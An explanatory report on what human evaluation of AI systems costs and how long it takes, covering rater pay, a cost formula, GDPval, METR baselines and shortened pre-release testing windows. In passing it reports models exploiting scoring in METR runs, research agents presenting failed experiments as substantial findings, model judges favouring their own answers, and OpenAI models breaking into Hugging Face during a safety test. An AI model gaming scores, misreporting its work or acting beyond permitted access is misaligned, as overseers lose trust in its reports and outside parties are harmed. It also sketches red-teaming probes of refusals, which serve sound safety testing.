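# What human evaluation of AI systems costs, and how much of a training budget should go to evaluation

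## What counts as evaluation, and why people are still needed for it

Evaluating an AI system means systematically assessing what it can do, how it behaves, how safe it is and how it affects the people who use it. Developers do this to choose between versions of a model, while buyers, governments and outside testing organisations do it to understand a particular system.

Suppose a developer has a language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers to whatever a user types) that already answers medical questions. The developer has just trained a replacement and wants to know whether it gives better medical answers. A doctor describes a healthy fifty-year-old who has had a first seizure and whose blood tests show nothing, then asks what should happen next. The old model writes four paragraphs and the new one writes six. They agree on most points, but the new answer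 is more thorough, the old one gets to the urgent step sooner, and there is no answer key to settle which is better.

MedQA, a popular set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, comes with an answer key, so a program can mark a model's choices without a doctor. But when Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, let clinicians put their own questions to pairs of models, only about a third of the questions resembled exam-style recall. Clinicians asked how to treat a particular patient, how to explain three kinds of headache in simple terms, and how to lay out a template for an infertility work-up. In about a fifth of the conversations, they wrote back to the model before choosing between the models, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't allow.

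In automatic scoring, a script compares the output with a stored answer, or runs the code a model wrote to see whether it works, and records a pass or a fail. In a human-judgement evaluation, the result depends on people who rate, compare, grade or probe the output. Andrew Ng's letter *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* divides applications in the same way. If a model has to extract the latest job title from a résumé, a developer can count how often it gets the title right, and the expensive part is labelling the test examples. If it has to summarise a customer's emails, there are many good summaries and many bad ones. Haldar, in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks*, points out that older machine learning mostly avoided this problem, since a spam filter either catches the spam or misses it. People use language models for work that requires interpretation, where success is often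 a matter of opinion.

AI developers most often use "evals" to mean benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that a program usually marks, according to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). So a model can pass its evals without anyone reading what it wrote. Benchmarks are repeatable, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, suggests them particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But it also says they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice.

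### What people do that a script cannot

In the simplest arrangement, a rater reads one answer and scores it on a scale, often from one to five. A rater is anyone who judges outputs, from a crowd worker to a specialist. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged health answers, and groups the qualities they judged into six: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. A script can check that a drug's name appears, but it has no good way to tell whether the answer left out something that matters for the patient, or whether a frightened person could follow it. The weakness of a scale is that raters may apply it differently, so an answer that gets a four from one rater may get a three from another.

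Pairwise comparison avoids that problem. The rater sees two outputs for the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and says which is better. This is almost exactly the developer's question. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) reports a comparison of several models with and without retrieval, which has a model look up documents before answering. The raters were seven medical professionals, ranging from third-year students to a board-certified physician. They significantly preferred Gemini and Llama without retrieval (for Llama, on only six pairs), and had no significant preference for either version of the ChatGPT models. A developer who had added retrieval to all of them, assuming it would help, would have made two products worse in these raters' judgment.

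Researchers commonly turn many such choices into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a score *s* and sets the probability that model A beats model B at 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If the scores are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

A rater's choice between two answers doesn't show the reason for it, though. The rater may have picked the safer answer or just the better-written one. Expert grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a score for each, separates those reasons. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians pick a winner between medical answers, then score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or below means a clinically meaningful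 failure. The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18% of its ratings, while the model second from the bottom in preference failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures are not a safety ranking, but they do show that a preference score can hide a safety problem. Applying a rubric takes expert knowledge, and often so does writing one. Even with experts, the criteria are partly personal. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with experience of grading in business schools each wrote their own rubric for the same exam questions, and they often gave the same response different partial credit.

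Red teaming, a deliberate search for harmful or unwanted behaviour, needs people for their inventiveness. A tester reads a refusal, guesses what might get round it and tries again. In a pilot by NIST (2025), red teamers tried to make one chatbot give away the plots of television series, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, and tried to make another suggest recipes containing ingredients that the user could not eat. Afterwards they were asked in a questionnaire whether they had had to adapt their strategy. A fixed list of prompts cannot adapt, and it contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Some red teaming now uses models to attack other models. For the medical model, a red teamer might pose as a patient who wants a dangerous dose confirmed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that such exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, without establishing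 whether anybody could have used it, and that they rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

Answering that objection means measuring people as well as the model. A human baseline records how well people do on the tasks given to the AI system, or how long they take. If a new model gets 70% of a set of diagnoses right, the developer can't tell whether that is a good score until some doctors have tried the same set. The comparison is easy to get wrong, for instance by giving the people less time or different tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should therefore state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why and justify the reference point they used instead.

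An uplift trial goes furthest by comparing what people achieve with and without an AI system's help, ideally after assigning them to the two conditions at random. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through at home. Some could consult one of three language models, while the control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. When the models were given the whole scenario and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group.

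The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the needed information, and people often failed to pick the right suggestion out of those the model made. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients scored better than the real ones, and their results tracked the real ones only weakly. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models in the trial, are old by now, and newer ones may get more out of a vague first message. But the developer could not learn that from exam scores, or from doctors comparing finished answers, because neither involves a patient. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the word "uplift" on the ground that it presupposes an improvement, and this trial is a fair example of why.)

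### How a model is made, and where evaluation comes in

Developers evaluate a model repeatedly, because making one takes many steps, and at nearly every step they need to know whether the last change helped.

Evaluation starts before the large training run, when a developer trains smaller models to find out which data, designs and settings work. Each of these experiments has to be evaluated to show which variant is better, and because there are so many, the developer relies on tests that a script can mark.

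The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They typically alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specification, so they evaluate the model repeatedly. Some of the rewards come from people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes it confusing to separate training costs from evaluation costs. A doctor who chooses between two answers does the same work whether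 the choice is used to train the model or to evaluate it, but the work belongs in the evaluation budget only when it is used for evaluation.

Next the developer builds the model into a product with filters, web search and other tools, any of which can change the answers a user sees. Before release, there may be red teaming, baselines, uplift trials and tests by outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators. After release, each update requires the developer to compare an old version with a new one again, still without an answer key. Even in a modest project, like the example in Ng's letter, a team that tries 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 test examples has 20,000 outputs to judge.

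Two terms distinguish the costs of these steps. The final training run is the computation that produced the released model, including both pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI, excludes developers' preparatory experiments from it. Development compute is all the computation used to develop the model, including experiments, failed runs, evaluations, the final training run and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model wrote).

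Final training runs use much less compute than research and development as a whole. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that they took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the following year, the estimates were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). These estimates have wide margins, and the denominator is all of a company's research compute over the period, including work on models that were never released. Still, the share spent on evaluation depends heavily on which total it is measured against. If a developer spends the equivalent of 10% of its final training run on evaluation, and that run is a tenth of its development compute, then evaluation equals 1% of development compute. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one could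 misjudge how seriously the developer takes evaluation.

### Expense, subjectivity, throughput

Human judgement raises budget questions because it is expensive, variable and slow. The people who can judge a medical answer are mostly doctors, whose time is expensive. Yang and colleagues found that the panels in their health studies generally had five members or fewer, probably partly because of the cost.

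Those few doctors also disagree. *MedSonor* (2026) introduces a medical model that works with sound recordings. Six physicians compared the model's answers with those of other models, and the two senior (attending) physicians agreed with each other 52.9% of the time. All six had only 18 comparisons in common, so the figure is rough. Annotators also struggle with simpler questions than which answer is better. In NIST's pilot, they read conversations and judged whether the chatbot had broken its rules. In a first, uncalibrated round, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. Haldar recommends that a company's technical leads review a batch of their raters' verdicts together, and he predicts that they will disagree with the raters and with one another.

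Human evaluation is also slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real professional tasks, experts needed more than an hour on average for each comparison. At that rate, one expert would need more than five working weeks to judge a single pair of outputs for each of the test's 220 public tasks, and by then the developer may well have another version to test. More raters would shorten the wait and average out some of the disagreement, but they would cost more. Developers also give part of the work to model judges, language models that rate outputs in place of people and make errors of their own.

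Before hiring any doctors, the developer with two medical models needs to work out what the comparison will cost and how much evaluation is enough, both for this decision and for the model as a whole. The cost depends on the number of answers, the number of raters for each answer, the minutes per judgement, the hourly pay for that kind of rater and the computing needed to produce the answers. People disagree widely about how much evaluation is enough, including about what any percentage should be a percentage of.

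## Pricing a human evaluation

A human evaluation has a fixed cost, which the developer pays once, and a running cost that grows with every judgement:

cost = set-up + items × raters per item × hours per judgement × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)

Set-up covers the work before the first rater starts, such as collecting the questions, writing the instructions and building the page where raters record their choices. Overhead is a percentage added to raters' pay to cover recruiting them, training them, checking their work and paying for judgements that the developer later discards.

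Suppose the developer with two medical models has 500 questions and wants three people to compare the two answers to each one. Trained annotators who earn $40 an hour and spend six minutes on each comparison would need 150 hours for the 1,500 comparisons. They would earn $6,000, and a 30% overhead would bring the bill to $7,800. Clinicians might charge $200 an hour and take 20 minutes per comparison, because they stop to check a dose or think about what an answer left out. They would need 500 hours, and the bill would be $130,000 with the same overhead.

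| | Trained annotators | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Minutes per comparison | 6 | 20 |
| Total hours | 150 | 500 |
| Hourly pay | $40 | $200 |
| Total pay | $6,000 | $100,000 |
| Total with 30% overhead | $7,800 | $130,000 |
| Cost per comparison | $5.20 | $86.67 |

Both examples are illustrations with round numbers, and they leave out set-up.

The clinicians cost almost 17 times as much as the annotators, more because of their higher pay than because they take longer. Raising only the annotators' pay, from $40 to $200 an hour, would bring their bill to $39,000, while raising their time alone, from six minutes to 20, would bring it to $26,000. The two increases multiply, and they tend to occur together because developers hire expensive people for the questions that take longest to judge. Overhead matters much less, since doubling it from 30% to 60% adds 23%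 to either bill.

The obvious way to save money is to give clinicians only the questions that need them. If annotators could handle 400 of the 500 questions (perhaps those about how clearly an answer explains something) and clinicians took the other 100, the whole evaluation would cost $32,240, about a quarter of the cost of using clinicians for all 500. But someone has to sort the questions first, and a question that looks simple to a layperson may not be.

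A set-up cost of $10,000 would more than double the annotators' bill but add only about 8% to the clinicians'. The developer can reuse the questions and instructions for the next model, so a high set-up cost is easier to justify if there will be many comparisons.

Overhead is easy to underestimate, mainly because of discarded work. If the developer throws out a fifth of the judgements because raters rushed or misread the instructions, it has to collect 1,875 to end up with 1,500. That is 25% more paid work, which uses up most of a 30% overhead allowance before the cost of recruitment or training.

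### From crowd workers to oncologists

Published prices for human judgement vary enormously, and they rarely cover quite the same kind of work.

Crowd workers, who do small tasks online and usually have no specialist knowledge, are near the bottom of the price range. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators for Fine-Grained Opinion* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of £0.41, or about $0.55, for one person to label one sentence. The workers were labelling opinions in text, not rating AI outputs. They marked what each opinion was about, which words expressed it and whether it was positive. If a sentence complained about a restaurant's salty lobster ravioli, for example, a worker would mark the ravioli as the subject, "salty" as the opinion and the verdict as negative.

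At that price, the medical developer's 1,500 comparisons would cost $825, but nobody can compare two long medical answers in the time it takes to label a sentence. A price per piece combines two terms of the formula, hours and pay. If a sentence takes one minute, $0.55 works out at $33 an hour, and if it takes three minutes, it works out at $11. A developer who borrows a piece rate from another task is also borrowing that task's time per judgement, so it's safer to time a few raters on the real items and pay by the hour. (Negi and colleagues' own interest was in replacing the workers. Their language models did the labelling for between 1.7 and 3.6 cents a sentence, though the models were better at finding individual phrases than at linking them correctly.)

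In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a large bank of Chinese university exam questions for testing language models. As part of the set-up, they paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to annotate and clean the questions. Two annotators reviewed each question independently, and 78,009 questions were kept. The cost was about 62 cents per question kept, or roughly 31 cents per review, which is less than the crowd price for a sentence.

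Part of the explanation may be that the experts were graduate students, whom Zhang and colleagues describe as having knowledge of the relevant subject. Each of the 38 earned about $1,280 on average for work spread over one to two months. A graduate student may be able to check an exam question in their own subject, but "experts" in a budget could mean students or senior specialists, and the price depends heavily on which.

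That $48,700 covered only the question bank. Zhang and colleagues set aside another $10,000, which paid 18 people to grade answers from 13 models, and they spent more than $5,000 on access to models and on running them. The question bank therefore took about three quarters of the listed spending. They used the human grades to check a model judge, which then did the routine scoring, so most of the human work was a one-off. By the end of 2025 they had tested nearly 60 models, so the question bank had cost a little over $800 per model.

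Specialist physicians are at the other end of the range. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labelling by expert oncologists, and notes that some tasks take several hours. That figure is a maximum from earlier work, so it would be a poor estimate of what an average doctor charges. At $500 an hour, the medical developer's 20-minute comparisons would cost $325,000, or $1.95 million if each took two hours.

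At these rates, it matters which items go to the experts. Unell and colleagues studied this choice for developers who want to know how closely a model judge agrees with people but can afford human labels for only part of their data. Their method draws 20 random batches of items and has other language models score the whole dataset, which is cheap. It then picks the batch on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole dataset, and people label only that batch. Across their tests, this cut the number of human labels needed by 32.5% compared with choosing a batch at random. On a medical dataset, the best saving was $1,041.67, or about two hours of an oncologist's time at the top rate. That saving is useful but small compared with the difference in cost between hiring an annotator and hiring an oncologist.

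### What OpenAI's GDPval would cost

*GDPval* is one of the few large evaluations with enough published detail for outsiders to estimate its cost. OpenAI built it to measure how well models do the work of 44 occupations, in fields including nursing, law, journalism and industrial engineering. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of which are public. In a typical task, the model must produce a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, slides or a legal memo, and may have files to read first.

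The task writers had 14 years of experience on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task then went through an average of five human reviews. All of this is set-up cost, as is the human professional's version of the work, which served as the baseline. The 220 published tasks each took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation, so producing the human versions would cost about $79,000.

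OpenAI hired more experts from each occupation to grade the work. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human version. That made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total for each model.

Graders took 109 minutes on average to judge a task for the first time. OpenAI values this time at $86, again using median wages, or about $47 an hour. A clinician's comparison in the illustration above cost almost exactly the same, with a much higher hourly rate but a much shorter judgement. If every comparison took 109 minutes, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Graders were probably quicker with tasks they had already seen, but the average over all comparisons was still more than an hour. At exactly an hour each, grading one model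 would cost about $94,000. OpenAI tested seven models this way, so the wages alone would come to between $660,000 and $1.2 million.

The actual cost was probably higher. OpenAI acknowledges that median wages probably understate the market price of such experienced people, and the estimate leaves out overhead. OpenAI says the experts were well compensated but has not published what it paid them.

In these comparisons, the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of cases. (Newer models have since replaced all seven.) The comparisons didn't show how bad the losing work was, and answering a new question about the same outputs can mean paying experts again. To find out for GPT-5, OpenAI paid other experts to rate its losing work. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% the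 second expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all.

In the same data, judging the work took much longer than producing it with a model. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals did, but reviewing a model's output took about a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, however quickly the model had produced it. OpenAI estimated the total time if a professional reviews the model's work and redoes it whenever it isn't good enough. By that estimate, GPT-5 made the professional only 1.12 times faster.

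OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the comparisons more cheaply. Its agreement with experts was 66%, compared with 71% between experts. To measure agreement, OpenAI scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement.

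Two graders who picked winners at random would agree half the time, so the experts were 21 points better than chance and the automated grader was 16 points better. The automated grader agreed with the experts less often when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models, which are the ones OpenAI most needs to evaluate. OpenAI connects this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. It also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader, some of them because they require internet access. OpenAI still recommends human experts, and offers the grader as a cheaper approximation.

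### Who gets paid, and for what

Most of the public information about the market for human judgement concerns training. AI developers and companies that adapt models to their own work either hire people directly or pay data-labelling firms such as Scale AI. In August 2024, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) described a market moving towards expensive expertise. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, told Goldman that data at the level of a middle-school pupil had once been good enough, but that his field had since needed high-school, then college and then expert level. Another founder complained that he now had to use lawyers to label data.

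Hourly pay in this market varies widely. Goldman recalls that OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing labelling work to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour, and whose labels helped make ChatGPT less toxic. An oncologist at $500 an hour earns more than 250 times as much. Raters may also receive less than the developer pays for each hour of their work, since a firm that recruits and manages them has to cover its own costs.

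Goldman also reports on CareYaya, a platform for people who care for the elderly, which was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers. CareYaya said its labelling costs had risen by 40% in a year because it needed specialists in ageing and dementia. To cut those costs, it had healthcare students and college professors do some of the labelling. In the formula, this lowers only hourly pay. The saving is riskier for an evaluation than it looks, because a student may not notice the mistake that the evaluation was supposed to find.

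Some evaluations pay their raters nothing. Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena) is a website that shows visitors two models' answers to a question they type and asks which is better. Visitors come to use the models, so the site can collect many votes without paying for them. But the developer has little say over who votes. Zhang and colleagues object that platforms of this kind often rely on people who lack expertise and can be swayed by an answer's style. A developer who wants doctors to judge medical answers will probably have to pay them.

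Large figures for spending on human data may cover work other than evaluation. Alex Ratner, the head of the labelling company Snorkel AI, told Goldman that corporate customers can spend millions of dollars on labelling and other data tasks, which can take up 80% of their time and AI budget. He sells labelling, so he has a reason to stress its importance. More importantly, his figures cover preparing data for models and don't show how much anyone spent on testing them.

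The same human judgement can be used for training or testing, so a developer has to record how it used each one to separate the two costs. Suppose a developer pays a data firm $10 million for expert comparisons, trains a model on 95% of them and keeps 5% for testing. It has spent $500,000 on evaluation, and counting the whole contract would overstate that by a factor of 20. The developer also has to divide the cost of recruiting and training raters, which serves both purposes, and can reasonably do so by hours worked.

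Invoice labels are not much help in telling evaluation spending from training spending. Zhang and colleagues list their $48,700 under data annotation, which in most companies' accounts would suggest training data, but they spent it on building a test. They have since released the full question bank, so other developers can now train on it. If developers do, the work will serve training as well, and the questions will become less useful for testing, because a model trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them.

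### Costs that are not wages

The running-cost part of the formula covers people's time, but some evaluations also require a developer to buy or build things. Zhang and colleagues spent $5,000 on access to models, and computing costs can be far larger. They also had to build a system that removed the answers from questions before sending them securely to models.

A developer may have to pay for set-up more than once, because a test no longer helps it choose between models if they all score about 95%. In July 2026, Cisco said it had developed an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure what they could do, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

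The same article also includes a price for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Published ones are easier to get, but descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data, so the test might partly measure recall.

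To build such a test responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about zero-days on the market for them, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 of them would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly 8 to 15 times the clinicians' bill in the medical example, before the cost of writing instructions or running a model. This is a set-up cost in the formula, but unlike a set of exam questions, a zero-day can quickly lose its value if the software's maker finds and fixes the flaw.

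Canal's figures are one contractor's account of what he would have to pay, and a different design might need fewer zero-days or none. One leading AI company told him that its model could instead search the open internet for new vulnerabilities. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be probing real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test.

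## How long human evaluation takes, and what happens when there is no time

In the clinicians' example, 500 hours of work cost $130,000. A large developer could find that money easily enough. The hours are harder to find, because doctors who can judge medical answers mostly have patients to see. How fast a panel works depends on how many qualified people are on it, how much time they have and how long each judgement takes:

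judgements per week = qualified raters × hours per rater per week ÷ hours per judgement

The two models could probably write all the answers in an afternoon, but grading them takes much longer. At 20 minutes each, the 1,500 comparisons take 500 hours. If the developer recruits 20 specialists who can each spare five hours a week, the grading takes five weeks.

Higher pay might persuade some specialists to give ten hours instead of five, and might attract new ones. But adding raters takes time. Say the developer decides on the first day to double the panel, and needs three weeks to find, vet and train another 20 people. The original 20 make 900 comparisons in those three weeks, and the enlarged panel makes the remaining 600 in the fourth, so the work takes four weeks instead of five.

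The developer can also try to shorten each judgement, for example by having people check a language model's work. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the time saved this way in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, a linguistics study that used 414 transcripts of people telling a story from pictures. Trained annotators need about ten minutes to mark which of 17 story elements a transcript contains, so the whole set would have taken them an estimated 69 hours. Instead, the model made a first pass in about three hours and people checked it in about 21, which cut the human time by 70%. However, a person who checks a finished answer may let through a mistake that they would not have made themselves. The saving would probably be smaller for medical comparisons, because a doctor who checks a model's verdict still has to read both answers.

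### Baselines for longer tasks

Human evaluation takes longer as AI systems do longer tasks. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, may produce a whole program or research paper that somebody has to read. If the evaluation needs a human baseline, somebody also has to do the same task.

METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI agents, has published unusually detailed information about its human baselines. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR times people doing the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The attempts covered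 148 of the 169 tasks, and the researchers estimated times for the other 21.

The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take seconds, and METR's own staff did those. Two sets of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, took up nearly all the hours.

The HCAST tasks, in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, take people from a minute to 30 hours. METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and had them work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. It kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 and took the geometric mean of the times for each task.

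The failed attempts used up hours too. On the longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time, partly because the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and try something easier. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their times for long tasks are too low because they come only from people who finished. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes the same criticism, and adds that attempts mostly stopped at eight hours. Nobody completed the contributor's task in a baseline attempt, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours a playtester reported. Both the contributor and the playtester earned more if that number was higher. The contributor is confident that both were honest, but does not trust estimates made this way.

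RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a training script run faster. Experts had eight hours per attempt and tried to score as highly as possible, so they had less reason to give up early. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports 71 expert attempts, which would total up to 568 hours of work. The experts could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than people would reach unaided.

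A baseline also depends heavily on who attempts the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainer's time is the better baseline for judging whether an agent could replace a maintainer, but few people know any given piece of code that well, and they have other work to do.

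These problems get worse as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than in the smaller set, and estimated the other 26. The extra tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates that range by resampling tasks and runs, which would not show whether its estimates of human times for long tasks are generally too high or too low.

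METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost all of its tasks. METR therefore needs even longer tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. If half of all attempts failed, timing three successful attempts would take about six attempts in total and cost $48,000.

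A developer could afford that, but a 160-hour task takes a programmer four weeks of full-time work, and hiring ten programmers doesn't make any of them finish sooner. A programmer with five hours a week to spare would need 32 weeks. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for such tasks, because many would have to quit their jobs.

Some programmers also no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it repeated an uplift trial of AI coding tools. It had 57 developers submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

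The missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI helps most, so METR considers its estimate of the speed-up unreliable. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which was part of the problem, but it thinks the main cause was that developers now expect more from AI. It is now considering higher rates for shorter, more intensive experiments. Higher pay may bring some developers back, though it will have to compensate them for work they increasingly find tedious.

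### When only a few people can judge the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied research questions for which no script can mark the result. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

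The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as substantial findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the paper he read. Bad writing like this makes each judgement take longer, and the researchers had already asked the agents for a more readable version.

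The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell in detail whether an agent had made progress. But they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, so they were not neutral. Each review took days of an expert's time, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Only a handful of people have worked on any one unpublished question, so a bigger budget would not have added many reviewers.

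Two rejections are weak evidence about how often such an agent would succeed. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve of the paper's co-authors was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true chance for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even with a 50% chance for each paper, both would fail 25% of the time.

The study is more informative about how the agents failed, because the researchers also went through the records of each run. They repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose final criticisms overlapped with the experts'. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. They plan to test newer models on more papers, and each paper will need another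 author who is willing to spend days on the work.

### Days instead of weeks

Human evaluation often has to fit between the end of a model's training and its release. Even an evaluation scored by a script can be hard to fit into that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 attempts in one evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, find the tools and settings that bring out its abilities, and restart runs that break. They also look for attempts in which the model may have passed by exploiting the scoring, and several people review each suspicious one. METR doesn't have the staff to cover every release, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measurement.

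In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they had far less time than before to study a model ahead of its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage that they reach before they can finish a large test. Hiring more staff doesn't help, because only the developer can raise the cap. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. The testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are assessing.

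OpenAI had already faced criticism over this in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that it had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one who called the change reckless. All three accounts summarise the same newspaper story, so they don't corroborate one another. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its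 policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

If the medical developer had one week instead of five, it could collect only 300 of its 1,500 comparisons. It could keep three raters per question and drop 400 of the 500 questions. It could also cover 300 questions with one rater each, but then it couldn't see where raters disagree. To finish everything in a week, it would need 100 specialists instead of 20.

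Red teaming is even harder to fit into less time. Five people working full-time for five weeks put in 1,000 hours, as do 200 people working five hours each. The five can build on what they discovered the week before, while many of the 200 will probably find the same easy attacks. A developer that reports its red-teaming hours should therefore also report how many people did the work and how long it took.

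Developers can take some of this work out of the final weeks by automating it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes new rounds of automated red teaming, alongside internal and external testing for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). OpenAI also tests the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Once a person has found an attack, a script can repeat it continuously on every later version with little extra human time, leaving red teamers more time to look for new attacks.

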